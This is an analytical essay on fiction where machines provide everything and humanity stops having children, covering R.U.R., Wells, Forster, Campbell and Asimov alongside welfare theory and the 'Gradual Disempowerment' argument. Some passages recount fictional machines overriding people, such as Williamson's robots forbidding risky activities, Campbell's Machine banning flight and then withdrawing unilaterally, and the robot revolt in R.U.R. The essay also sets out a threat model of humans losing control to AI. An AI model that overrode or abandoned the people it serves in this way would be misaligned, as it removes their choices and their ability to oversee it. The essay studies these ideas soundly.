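# Fiction in which machines provide everything and humanity stops having children, and what it says about maximising human welfare

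## What the scenario is and the argument it suggests

Since the 1920s, some science fiction writers have imagined a future in which machines provide everything and people stop having children. In a simple version, the machines grow the food, build the houses, treat the sick and keep everyone amused. Nobody has to work and few people are unhappy, but fewer children are born each year. Schools close, then whole districts empty, and the machines keep maintaining a city whose youngest resident is sixty. Eventually the last people die comfortably of old age.

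A *depopulation scenario* is a future in which machines supply what people want, births stay below replacement level, and the human population shrinks without violence.

- Machines supply what people want.
- The machines are not hostile to people.
- Births stay below the level that would keep the population constant.
- Nobody kills anybody.

The abundance in the first condition is usually called *post-scarcity*, meaning that machines supply goods and services so cheaply that nobody needs to work for them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Automation* calls freedom from labour through machinery a common utopian dream, and gives Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) as an example.

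The condition on births uses two terms from demography. The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. The *replacement rate* is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration, about 2.1 where child mortality is low. At this rate, each woman has, on average, one daughter who lives long enough to have children herself. Roughly 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so one daughter per woman means about 2.05 children, and the few girls who die young bring the figure to 2.1. The condition can therefore hold while people are still having children. At a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, though whether such a fall would ever reach zero is a separate question.

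Several other endings resemble this one but don't meet all of its conditions. In a robot revolt, the machines are hostile. In *The Terminator* (1984), for example, a military computer decides that people are a threat and makes war on them. In stories of enslavement, such as *The Matrix* (1999), machines hold people captive inside a simulated world. P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992) also has empty schools and an ageing population, but the cause is an unexplained worldwide sterility. Its people badly want children, and no machine has made them comfortable. Poverty can also shrink a population. Ireland lost well over a million people to hunger, disease and emigration after the potato crop failed in 1845. Some works combine this scenario with another ending, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which births have already stopped when the robots revolt.

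The scenario also differs from the usual worries about automation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the fears that displaced the utopian dream: that machines might exhaust or poison the world or give people the means to destroy it, that people might become slaves to their machines or grow machine-like themselves, and that a society wholly dependent on machinery would be helpless if it broke down. None of these fears is about births, and most require a disaster or a breakdown, whereas in a depopulation scenario the machinery can work perfectly to the end.

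### What the machines would be supplying

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups (*Well-Being*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Derek Parfit, 1984).

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple form of the view, a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, so a long enough life of the faint pleasure an oyster might feel would be better than eighty full human years. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experience, such as writing a great novel, without their ever suspecting it was unreal. Many people think it would be a mistake to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

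Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, someone who wanted to write a novel does not get what they wanted in the experience machine, because they have not written one. The theory owes much of its influence to economists, who could not measure pleasure but could infer preferences from choices. It gives implausible results when desires are strange or manufactured. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people crave it strongly every morning. With an endless free supply, the addict satisfies many desires but seems no better off.

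According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, or living according to one's own judgment. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither like nor want it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which these goods benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

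What counts as success for a machine depends on which of these theories it follows. Take a woman who lives contentedly with machines for company and never has a child. For a hedonist, her life goes as well as it feels. For a desire theorist, much depends on whether she wanted children or wanted humanity to continue, since such a wish can go unfulfilled without her feeling the lack. On an objective list that includes close human relationships, her life may be missing something even if she would deny it. All three theories assess how good a life is for the person who lives it, but they don't settle whether it is better for more such people to exist. The total, average and person-affecting views in population ethics deal with that question.

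### Extinction by contentment

A *welfare-maximising machine* is a machine that chooses whatever action scores highest on some measure of human welfare. If such machines ran a post-scarcity economy, the depopulation scenario could follow from five premises:

1. People build machines to maximise human satisfaction.
2. The machines succeed.
3. Satisfied people have too few children to replace themselves.
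4. Nothing in the machines' objective counts people who do not yet exist.
5. Nothing else reverses the decline.

The conclusion is that humanity dies out because its machines did what it asked of them: extinction by contentment.

The argument depends most on the third premise, a claim about human behaviour that demographers can at least partly check. The premise does not specify why satisfied people would have so few children, and the reason differs between stories. In some, people have lost their purpose, in others their competence, and in others machines offer pleasures that crowd out family life. Evidence for one of these mechanisms may not support the others.

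The fourth premise explains why the machines do not intervene. Even a machine that tracked the birth rate would have no reason to act on it if its objective covered only people already alive. But the premise may not be enough on its own. If living people want grandchildren, or want the species to continue, the decline frustrates desires the machines are supposed to satisfy, so the machines have a reason to act even if they give no weight to the unborn. The argument therefore also requires either that living people do not much mind the decline or that the machines' objective ignores such wishes.

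The word "satisfaction" is also ambiguous. It can mean a feeling of contentment or the fulfilment of people's desires, and Nozick's machine shows that someone can have the first without the second. A drug might produce the feeling, but fulfilling desires requires changing the world, and some of those desires are for children. Someone who reads the first premise in terms of desires and the third in terms of feelings is using the word in two different senses.

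The fifth premise is the broadest, because it has to exclude every other source of recovery, including governments, religious communities, a change of fashion and a decision to rebuild the machines. It also has to hold for generation after generation. The argument is a prediction and includes no premise that the outcome would be bad, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that a painless, voluntary end is a tragedy.

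### Where the theme sits among stories about AI

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted the visions of intelligent machines in these works into four hopes, each paired with a fear. Immortality, the hope of living far longer, is paired with inhumanity, the fear that people would stop being themselves in the process. Ease, in which nobody has to work, is paired with obsolescence, in which nobody needs the workers. Gratification, in which AI gives people whatever they desire, is paired with alienation, in which people no longer need one another. Dominance, or power over other people, is paired with an uprising by the machines that supplied that power.

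The depopulation scenario combines ease and obsolescence with gratification and alienation. Machines take over the work, so human labour is no longer needed. They also provide companionship, so people need each other less, and fewer of them form the couples and households in which children are usually born. The scenario excludes uprising by definition. Immortality would work against it, because a population doesn't shrink if nobody dies, however few children people have.

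Cave and Dihal's classification fits the theme less well in its treatment of control. In their scheme, whether a hope turns into its matching fear depends on people's control over the machines. But in a depopulation scenario the machines may obey every instruction, and people would lose control, if at all, by ceasing to use it.

Cave and Dihal also tested the eight ideas on the public in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019). With a colleague at the BBC, they put one sentence about each idea to an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom. Respondents rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

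| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Fear | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 29% | 13% | Obsolescence | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | Alienation | 8% | 51% |
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | Inhumanity | 8% | 38% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | Uprising | 7% | 45% |

The two fears that make up the depopulation theme worried more people than a machine uprising did. More surprisingly, nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about the sentence for gratification, which described AI as a perfect friend, ready to listen and to meet every desire. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the darker scenario behind the cheerful wording, and link this to the earlier paper's claim that "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible".

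The survey's sentence for obsolescence mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs. It therefore overlapped with alienation, so the two scores of 51 per cent do not independently measure two distinct fears. People can also worry about an outcome without expecting it. Only 18 per cent thought alienation likely to come true, while 25 per cent thought it unlikely. The survey was also done before chatbots became everyday companions for many people.

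### What a story can establish

A theme can recur for a century and frighten half the public without being likely to come true. The standard statement of this point is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as soon as they hear about advanced AI. These people don't believe the films, but they treat them as something like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here.

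His main objection is that a story contains no probabilities. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with detail. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. The same applies to the five premises above, which all hold in a story because the novelist decides that they do. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

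Yudkowsky adds that most of the work in predicting anything is finding the hypotheses worth considering. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one future among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and 98 of those are needed just to narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has taken a candidate from a scriptwriter without the 98 bits of evidence needed to justify considering it.

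The number of depopulation stories is also poor evidence for or against depopulation being likely. Writers borrow from each other and pick plots that make good reading. A future of abundance in which families go on having two or three children gives a novelist little to work with, which would make decline look more common than it should. But the bias can also run the other way. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity simply going extinct, without warning or successor, because it would not be much fun to watch.

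*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends fiction as a way of opening scenarios to public reasoning, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and give far-fetched ones a fair hearing. A story about depopulation can make it plausible that abundance, harmless machines and a vanishing population could occur together without obvious contradiction. Fiction can also show what an objective leaves out. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They forbid almost everything a person might enjoy doing, because almost everything carries some risk. Readers can see that the directive left out freedom without believing that such robots are likely.

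Nozick's experience machine works in the same way. It is a short piece of fiction that nobody offers as a forecast, yet it counts against hedonism if the reader would refuse to plug in. A single counterexample, however improbable, shows that a rule is incomplete, so Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to this use of stories. A depopulation story can show that "maximise human satisfaction" leaves something out, but it cannot show that engineers would give a machine so crude an instruction, or that people living under such a machine would stop having children.

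## People who are no longer needed: R.U.R. and related stories

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a company builds robots because they are cheap, and births stop even though nobody has told a machine to make people happy. It is the earliest full statement of the depopulation theme found so far, but an older one may well exist, since writers had already been imagining machines that displace people for half a century. Čapek finished the play in April 1920, according to Jiří Holý's *Karel Čapek* (2018). The book came out that November, and the National Theatre in Prague staged the play in January 1921.

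R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company with a factory on a remote island. The factory makes robots from artificial living matter, not metal. It mixes the matter in vats, spins nerves and veins, and assembles the bodies on a production line. The robots look human, feel almost nothing and last up to twenty years. They cannot reproduce, and the company makes female models only because customers expect maids and typists to be women.

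Early in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a visitor, Helena Glory, hears a sales talk about the economics of robots. In David Wyllie's full English translation (2010), a robot costs the company $120 to make, does the work of two and a half people and costs at most three quarters of a cent an hour to run, food included. Factories that don't buy robots go bankrupt. A loaf of bread already costs two cents, and Busman, the commercial director, expects it to cost a tenth of a cent within five years. Harry Domin, who runs the company, goes further and sincerely promises post-scarcity. Within ten years, he says, nothing will cost anything, nobody will have a job, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

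### A week without a birth

The next act takes place ten years later. Helena has married Domin, and robots do the world's work. During those years, workers smashed robots, people gave the robots weapons to defend themselves, and governments then bought them as soldiers. Helena worries that the men are hiding something, so she sends her nurse, Nana, to fetch the latest newspapers, now a week old, from Domin's bedroom. One reports that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders. Long before the robots rebel, therefore, the play breaks the condition that nobody kills anybody.

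In the same papers, Helena finds a short notice that, once again, a week has passed without a recorded birth. The words "once again" show that the crisis is not new. Nana immediately says that God has made women barren because people tried to create life as he did. Helena wants another answer and asks two of the company's senior men.

Alquist, the head of construction, spends his days laying bricks because it calms him. He tells Helena that people have stopped having children because nobody needs them: "Because we've entered into paradise." He says people no longer have to work, suffer or even reach for their food, and have given themselves up to pleasure. He calls the world "Harry Domin's Sodom" and says that humanity must drop like a dead flower.

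Dr Gall, the head of research, first admits that scientists don't understand why people have stopped having children. When pressed, he says there are too many workers for the work and mankind is no longer needed. He adds that it is almost as if making robots had offended nature.

The two answers overlap. Alquist also says that women will not bear children to men who have become superfluous, which is close to Gall's point about labour. In Čapek's Czech text of *R.U.R.* (1920), Alquist adds that people no longer grow old from work, children or poverty. This treats children as another form of toil, which a life of ease leaves out. His speech therefore gives three explanations for the lack of births: pleasure crowds children out, comfortable people decline the burden of having them, and women reject superfluous men as fathers.

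Čapek also leaves it unclear whether people cannot have children or will not. Alquist talks of refusal, Nana of barrenness, and Gall of a force of nature that nobody can resist. Helena's case fits refusal badly. She lives in great comfort, but after ten years of marriage she grieves that she has no child, and stands at a mirror asking why God gave her none. Zero births worldwide also looks more like a curse than like millions of separate decisions, because some couples would still have chosen to have children.

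### What the stage version changed

Many English readers know a different version of the play. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) identifies three differing English versions, all with a 1923 copyright. One is a stage text credited to the translator Paul Selver and the actor-manager Nigel Playfair, which Blackbird reprinted as Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2022). This version keeps Alquist's prediction that mankind will be destroyed but omits his speech about paradise, and only Gall explains why no children are being born.

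| | Czech text | Wyllie's full translation | 1923 stage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alquist blames "paradise" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Women refuse children to superfluous men | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gall says robots have made people unnecessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universities petition for limits on robots | No | No | Yes |
| The public would kill anyone who tried to stop production | Yes | Yes | Yes |

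In Čapek's stage version, Gall says the universities are sending in long petitions to restrict robot production, because otherwise mankind will die out "through lack of fertility". The company's shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt to production, Gall replies that nobody has the courage.

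The origin of the petitions is uncertain. Čapek's play appeared in Prague in two versions, in 1920 and 1921, and the scholar Robert Philmus questioned in 1971 which of them Selver had translated. The lines may come from Čapek's first edition, or the English adapters may have written them. The adapters made other large changes. Kamila Kinyon, in *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999), regrets that Selver's translation removed Damon, a robot she considers central to the play's philosophy.

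The cuts matter for anyone who cites *R.U.R.* on falling births, because a reader of the stage version would take it for a story about economic redundancy and miss the full text's moral argument against luxury. Čapek did not publicly choose between the two explanations. Holý quotes him writing in 1922 that all the characters are right, from Domin with his dream of a higher humanity to the robots. Holý nevertheless thinks that Alquist, Helena and Nana carry more weight than the technocrats, and he summarises the play as showing that people freed from work degenerate and stop having children. If he is right, the stage version left out the explanation Čapek favoured.

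### Helena burns the formula

Helena acts on what the two men tell her. In Čapek's full text, she asks Gall what would happen if production suddenly stopped. He says it would be a terrible blow because people would have to go back to where they had been, unless it was already too late. She then takes both copies of old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make the living matter, and burns them. When the men later demand a reason, she says that people have stopped having children and that none would ever be born while the factory kept running.

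She does not know that the robots have already begun a worldwide revolt, or that the managers were counting on the manuscript. With robots surrounding the house, the managers agree to trade it for safe passage by ship, but Domin opens the safe and finds it empty. Some of the men take comfort in thinking that the robots will now wear out within twenty years, and that a few savages on an island could begin the human race again.

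In R.U.R., the robots' revolt ends humanity before childlessness can. They kill everyone except Alquist, and because births had already stopped, there is no younger generation among the dead. If the robots had stayed obedient, the youngest people alive could have lived for decades more. Helena's act also tested Gall's theory by removing the robots he held responsible for the lack of births, but nobody survives to show whether births would have resumed. At the end of the play, two robots have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

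### A decline that nobody orders

During the siege the men argue over whom to blame. Alquist blames science, and Gall confesses that he altered some of the robots. Busman, who is finishing the accounts, calculates that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in a million, so his experiments can hardly matter. Busman thinks the problem is the number of robots, which nobody decided on. Customers everywhere wanted them, the company filled the orders, and each new order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

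Busman's explanation of the revolt fits the fall in births equally well, because Gall blames the number of robots for that too. A robot is cheaper than a worker, so a factory that buys robots can undercut one that doesn't, and the others must buy robots or close. Prices fall, which pleases the public, and the displaced workers have nothing to do. If Gall is right, births then fall as people become superfluous. A factory owner who orders robots causes only a tiny part of that decline, and refusing to buy them would not prevent it.

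Suppose a billion people can each buy one robot. Each robot earns its buyer $100 and does $1,000 of harm, spread evenly over everyone. A buyer gains $100 and personally loses a millionth of a dollar from that purchase, so each person has reason to buy. But if everyone buys, each person gains $100 and loses $1,000. Economists call this a collective action problem. Better information does not solve it by itself, because people who have read the birth statistics still gain individually by buying a robot.

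Someone would have to limit robot production for all buyers at once. In the stage version nobody does, because the people who see the danger can only petition, while those with the power to act profit from the robots or want them for war. In the full text, Gall says that the public would lynch anyone who tried to take away its life of ease.

The argument about extinction by contentment starts with machines built to maximise human satisfaction. The machines in *R.U.R.* have no such goal, and their customers want only cheaper workers. If people can dwindle this way, then giving machines a better definition of welfare would not be enough to prevent it, because no machine chose the outcome.

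### Before and after Čapek

Two Victorian writers had already explored parts of this idea. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar warned that machines were evolving faster than people. The scholar expects people to survive as the machines' well-treated servants, much as horses and dogs live with people, and he doesn't predict that they will stop having children. In George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves. As people have less need to exert themselves, their numbers fall, and the survivors, most of them soft and feeble-minded, have only a few sickly children. This is very close to a depopulation scenario, forty years before *R.U.R.*, but Eliot gives it only a few lines in a short satirical essay and attributes it largely to enfeeblement,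 the loss of ability that comes from leaving everything to machines.

The British writer S. Fowler Wright took up the theme in "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* printed in 1929. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, summarises its plot. Wright extends the pace of invention in his own time into the far future. Machines first stop needing people to service them, then begin to reproduce themselves and design their own offspring. By the end they have taken over completely and humanity is extinct. Wright treats this as the next stage of evolution. In his telling, only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery and the conditions for building more could have prevented it.

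The turning point in Wright's sequence comes when machines can continue even if people disappear. Until then, a machine that harmed its attendants would harm itself. The robots in *R.U.R.* never quite reach that point, because they cannot make more robots without a human formula. Once Helena burns it, both species face extinction.

"Automata" is weaker evidence for a theory about births, however. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the story's takeover and the extinction that follows without mentioning a falling birth rate, so it gives no reason to list the story among those in which contented people stop having children. It also calls the crash in births in *R.U.R.* "unexplained", which fits Gall's first reply, but Alquist is certain of the cause.

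Unlike the people in R.U.R., those in John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) still have something to contribute, even though their machines are far better than Čapek's robots. People and intelligent machines work side by side, with human creativity complementing machine logic. Invaders from another solar system bring about the end of humanity.

### Institutions that no longer depend on people

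The idea that people are safe only while someone needs them has a modern, non-fictional version. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system attempting a takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
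2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so simply by being necessary. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs staff.
3. If AI can do the work and the thinking, institutions depend on people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
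5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies with great wealth and few employees can, for example, lobby for laws that suit them.
6. At the end of the process people can no longer obtain resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to recover.

This closely resembles Busman's avalanche. Each firm or ministry replaces people for a sensible local reason, and the harm comes from all the replacements together. The second step adds something Čapek only hints at when governments in the stage version ignore the universities, which they can do because their armies no longer consist of citizens.

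States that depend on oil revenue are the usual evidence for that step. A ruler who can sell oil has less need to tax the public and so less reason to bargain with it. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained a democracy with generous public services. Norway had strong institutions beforehand, which suggests that rights won while people were needed can outlast the need. But oil leaves most jobs in place, and no country has yet shown what happens when a government can do without nearly all of its people's work.

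Another objection is that AI systems which reliably served their users would give people the means to resist. An honest AI adviser could tell a voter that her influence was slipping and help millions like her to organise. This would help a great deal if ignorance were the main obstacle, but less in a race between competitors, because a loyal adviser to a factory owner in *R.U.R.* would have told him to buy robots. To prevent such a race, the advisers would also have to make binding agreements easier to reach and enforce, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

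Ownership might also replace labour as a source of power. A retired person with shares and a vote commands resources without working for anyone, and a society could give everyone a stake in the machines. But this protects people only while the state enforces their property rights, which leads back to the question of why it would keep doing so. I would not treat the argument as a forecast, since each step could fail, but it identifies the protection people get from their labour being needed, which they rarely notice because they have never been without it.

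The endings also differ. In a depopulation scenario, the machines go on providing everything and contented people stop having children. Kulveit and his colleagues do not predict this. In their scenario, people who had lost all influence might be poor, and their numbers might fall because they could not get what they needed.

### Does being unneeded stop people having children?

Gall never explains why people who are no longer needed as workers would stop having children. He says nature is offended, but not how that would prevent births. Rabbits do no work for people, and they have more young when food is plentiful. In biology, abundance usually raises fertility, the opposite of what Gall describes.

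The link also looks weak as an account of human motives. Most parents in rich countries have children because they want to love and raise a child or expect family life to be good, not to supply labour. A robot that sweeps the street doesn't change those reasons, and one that did the washing and the night feeds would remove some reasons against having children. Work was once a stronger motive. On a peasant farm, children herd animals and weed fields, and later they support their parents in old age. Machines and pensions can remove that motive, which would explain smaller families but not a complete end to births.

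Being unneeded might lower births in less direct ways. Alquist's remark about superfluous men suggests one. If women look for partners with a secure income or a respected place in the world, men who lose both may find it harder to marry. In the economy Domin promises, everything is free and income would hardly matter, so any such effect would have to come from the loss of respect. People without a role might also stop believing that there is a future worth bringing a child into. Both ideas are plausible, but only data on automation and births could show how large these effects are.

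Being unneeded could also be a reason to have children, though none of Čapek's characters raises this. A baby depends completely on its parents, so having one could make people needed again, unless machines had taken over parenting too.

Being unneeded explains a falling population much better when somebody else controls the breeding. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and lorries had taken over their work, so owners stopped breeding them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so losing their jobs would not reduce their numbers in the same way. It could still reduce them if people also lost the homes, land and income they need to raise a family, which would make Kulveit's scenario a closer parallel to the horses than anything in Alquist's paradise.

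## Comfort and the loss of ability

In *R.U.R.*, people dwindle after losing their place in the world. Other writers blame comfort itself. They argue that people develop strength, skill and curiosity because they need them, and will eventually lose these qualities in a world where they don't. In their account, people who no longer strive for anything then stop having children.

This argument claims both that depending on machines lowers the number of births and that it leaves people unable to recover from a fall in births, whatever caused it. A story can support either claim without the other.

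### Wells and the Eloi

H. G. Wells gave the argument its best-known form in his novel *The Time Machine* (1895). An inventor known only as the Time Traveller goes to the year 802,701 and finds that the Thames valley has become a garden, with no weeds, gnats or disease. Its people, the Eloi, are small, pretty and easily tired. They eat fruit in crumbling palaces and soon lose interest in their visitor. On his first evening, the Traveller arrives at an explanation for their weakness: "Strength is the outcome of need; security sets a premium on feebleness."

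His reasoning is Darwinian. Hardship favours people who are strong, clever and loyal, because the others die. Once humanity has ended disease, hunger and war, the weak survive as easily as the strong, and may even do better, because strong people fret when their energy has no outlet. He thinks family feeling fades for the same reason. Jealousy and fierce parental devotion once protected children from danger, and without the danger they only make people uncomfortable.

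None of this explains why there would be fewer people. Natural selection changes which people have children, and a population can grow feebler without shrinking. The Time Traveller explains the abandoned buildings separately, guessing that the Eloi deliberately limited births and that these checks on population growth "had succeeded too well".

The Time Traveller also admits that his theory was plausible in the way most wrong theories are. He soon discovers the Morlocks, descendants of the working class, who live underground, tend the machines and eat the Eloi. Because of this killing, the novel doesn't fit the depopulation scenario, and it is incomplete to describe the Eloi simply as victims of comfort. But he never gives up the part of his theory about ability. Late in the book he still thinks that the human intellect destroyed itself by aiming at comfort and ease.

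### Births by committee

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone underground, each in a six-sided room where buttons summon food, music, a bath or a bed. One Machine supplies these things worldwide. Vashti, a lecturer, knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one, and people no longer touch each other. They still have children, so in this story comfort and isolation are not enough to end births.

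They continue because the authorities manage them:

- Vashti has had several children. Public nurseries raised them, and the official handbook says that parents' duties end at the moment of birth.
- One of her fellow passengers on an air-ship is going home from Sumatra, where the authorities had sent him to father children. Young men on the same ship are travelling to fill the rooms of people who have died.
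- Her son Kuno asks to become a father. The Committee refuses, because it does not want his type passed on.
- The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, on the theory that an athlete would be unhappy in such a world.
- Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a bad lecture. The Machine refuses, because deaths may not exceed births.

The last rule keeps the population from shrinking, because if fewer children were born, more people would have to go on living. Forster therefore describes a stable population, and the killing of infants would disqualify the story even if the population were shrinking.

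These people have lost their understanding of the Machine. Each worker knows one small part of it, and everyone who understood the whole is dead. When the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, begins to fail, people complain to its committee and then get used to gasping sounds in their music and stinking bath water. Later the beds fail to appear, the air turns foul and the communication system stops. The underground population, which was still having enough children to replace itself, dies in the dark, although Kuno believes that exiles on the surface will survive.

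### Curiosity in "Twilight"

In John W. Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), the machines keep working perfectly. A scientist from 3059 is thrown seven million years into the future, overshoots on his way back and lands in 1932, where he tells his story to the driver who picks him up. In one future city, which had stood empty for at least 150,000 years, a restaurant served him a meal, the taxis were clean and the lights of a house came on as he reached the door. Small, gentle people with large heads still lived in a few other cities. Humanity had abandoned Pluto and the moons and was coming home from Neptune.

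In one city of 100,000 people, one child is born each month, and some residents live as long as 3,000 years. To stay constant, a population needs yearly births equal to its size divided by the average lifespan. If everyone lived 3,000 years, the city would need 100,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 33 births a year, but it has 12. It would still shrink by only about 20 people a year because so few die, which makes the steep fall in births hard to notice.

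The traveller says that the race was growing sterile, so people are not choosing to be childless. The residents treat the few children they have almost with respect, and take great care that nobody treads on their toes. He also says he could see in people's faces that humanity was dying because they had lost their curiosity. Campbell describes both the sterility and the loss of curiosity but never connects them. A lack of curiosity would not make a couple infertile, but it could stop anyone from looking for a cure.

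These people have kept much of their ability. One of them, Reo Lantal, helps the traveller by doing mathematics in his head that would have taken the traveller far too long, though he does it only when asked. But they have lost the means to recover. Someone turned off the thinking machines long ago, and nobody knows how to restart them. Their ancestors left their knowledge in sound recordings, but the language has changed so much that nobody can understand the recordings.

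Before leaving, the traveller deciphers some records, restarts five of the thinking machines and orders them to build a machine that is curious. That machine would succeed humanity, but people would still have no more children. Campbell's 1935 story returns to the same future billions of years later, when humanity and most of the machines are gone. ITTDB's *Night*, an entry in an online database of time-travel stories, quotes a line from the story saying that the last of humanity "was allowed to end", which suggests that something could have prevented the end but did not.

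### The machine that leaves

In Campbell's "The Machine", printed in *Astounding* in February 1935, the caretaker recognises the harm it is doing. The science fiction blogger mporcius (2021) recounts the plot in detail from the original magazines. Aliens on a distant planet built the Machine and told it to improve people's lives. It took over their government and economy, and after many generations the aliens had become ignorant and worshipped it as a god. The Machine decided that it was not really improving their lives and left. In the 1950s it came to Earth, where it wiped out disease and vermin and again provided everything.

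By the early twenty-second century, most people on Earth spend their days lounging and playing games. A few hobbyists grow food in soil or read old books. One of them, Tal Mason, has built a propeller plane, but the Machine forbids flying it because it is too dangerous. Then every air car and food dispenser stops. The Machine announces that it is leaving for humanity's own good. It says the race will survive even if many people die, because the hobbyists know how to farm.

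According to mporcius, most people soon turn savage, and some turn to cannibalism. Mason and a small group flee north to an abandoned city, repair its twentieth-century equipment and fight off raiders. Within a few generations most of the savages have died out. The northerners' descendants then drift south, where food grows wild, lose the drive to work and begin to worship the memory of the Machine.

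In this story, the Machine chooses to leave a population that mostly cannot feed itself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the series that the story begins as one in which mankind breaks free of its mechanical benefactor, which overstates people's role, at least in this story. In the sequel, "The Invaders", set three thousand years later, people are idle again. Variety SF's *John Campbell's "The Invaders" (short story) & "Rebellion" (novelette)* (2012) compares them to Wells's Eloi and explains that the Machine had removed every threat to human life, even microbes, so people stayed safe after it left. Alien invaders then enslave humanity and breed it for work and intelligence. People drive them out only after another three thousand years, in "Rebellion".

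Campbell's remedy therefore fails on its own terms. The Machine has now left two planets, and it sets off to find a third.

### Why a machine built to satisfy people would stay

If the machine withdraws, the people harmed are alive at the time, while most of those who might benefit have not been born. Suppose a billion people each have 50 years left to live and rate their lives at 9 out of 10. If the machine stays, their remaining years total 450 billion points (1 billion × 50 × 9). If it leaves, half of them soon die and the rest live out their 50 years at 4 out of 10, for a total of 100 billion. A machine that counts only the satisfaction of people now alive will stay however feeble they become, because their feebleness does not lower the total while the machine keeps running.

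Even with numbers much more favourable to withdrawal, the machine should leave only if it gives weight to later generations, as Campbell's does when it puts the life of the race above the lives of individuals. The survivors would also have to stay capable for long enough to make up for the loss, and in the story they relapse.

A machine could also leave gradually. It might teach farming for thirty years before it closed the food dispensers, or keep the hospitals running and hand back the rest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compares this to bringing up a child. A parent who could go on tying a child's shoelaces eventually stops, so that the child learns. A machine that added up satisfaction over a whole lifetime might do the same, because people often enjoy being good at things and would later be glad of an effort they resented at the time, whereas a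 machine that looked only at how people felt today would keep doing everything for them. Russell doubts that people would accept machines treating them as children permanently, and points out that children cannot switch their parents off.

Gradual withdrawal is hard to carry out when several companies sell competing assistants, a problem Campbell avoided by having only one Machine. A student whose assistant declines to write her essay can open another. If one provider held back for its users' sake, they would switch to a rival and end up no more capable than before.

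### Asimov's Spacers

Isaac Asimov described a comfortable, robot-run society in more detail than any of the other writers here. The Spacers in his novels descend from emigrants from Earth who settled fifty planets. They live for three or four centuries, keep large numbers of robots and look down on the crowded, short-lived people of Earth.

Solaria, the setting of *The Naked Sun* (1957), is the extreme case. It has 20,000 people and 200 million robots, or 10,000 robots per person. Solarians live on vast estates and talk by projected image, and most find it disgusting to be in a room with another person. The state assigns spouses on genetic grounds. Doctors remove the foetus about a month after conception, and the child grows up on a farm staffed mainly by robots.

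Solaria has very few children, but enough to replace its people. Its government holds the population at 20,000. Because Solarians live about 350 years, that takes only about 57 births a year (20,000 ÷ 350). Solarians dislike nearly everything involved in having children but have them as a duty. As in Forster's story, a planned society sets the number of births regardless of how people feel about it.

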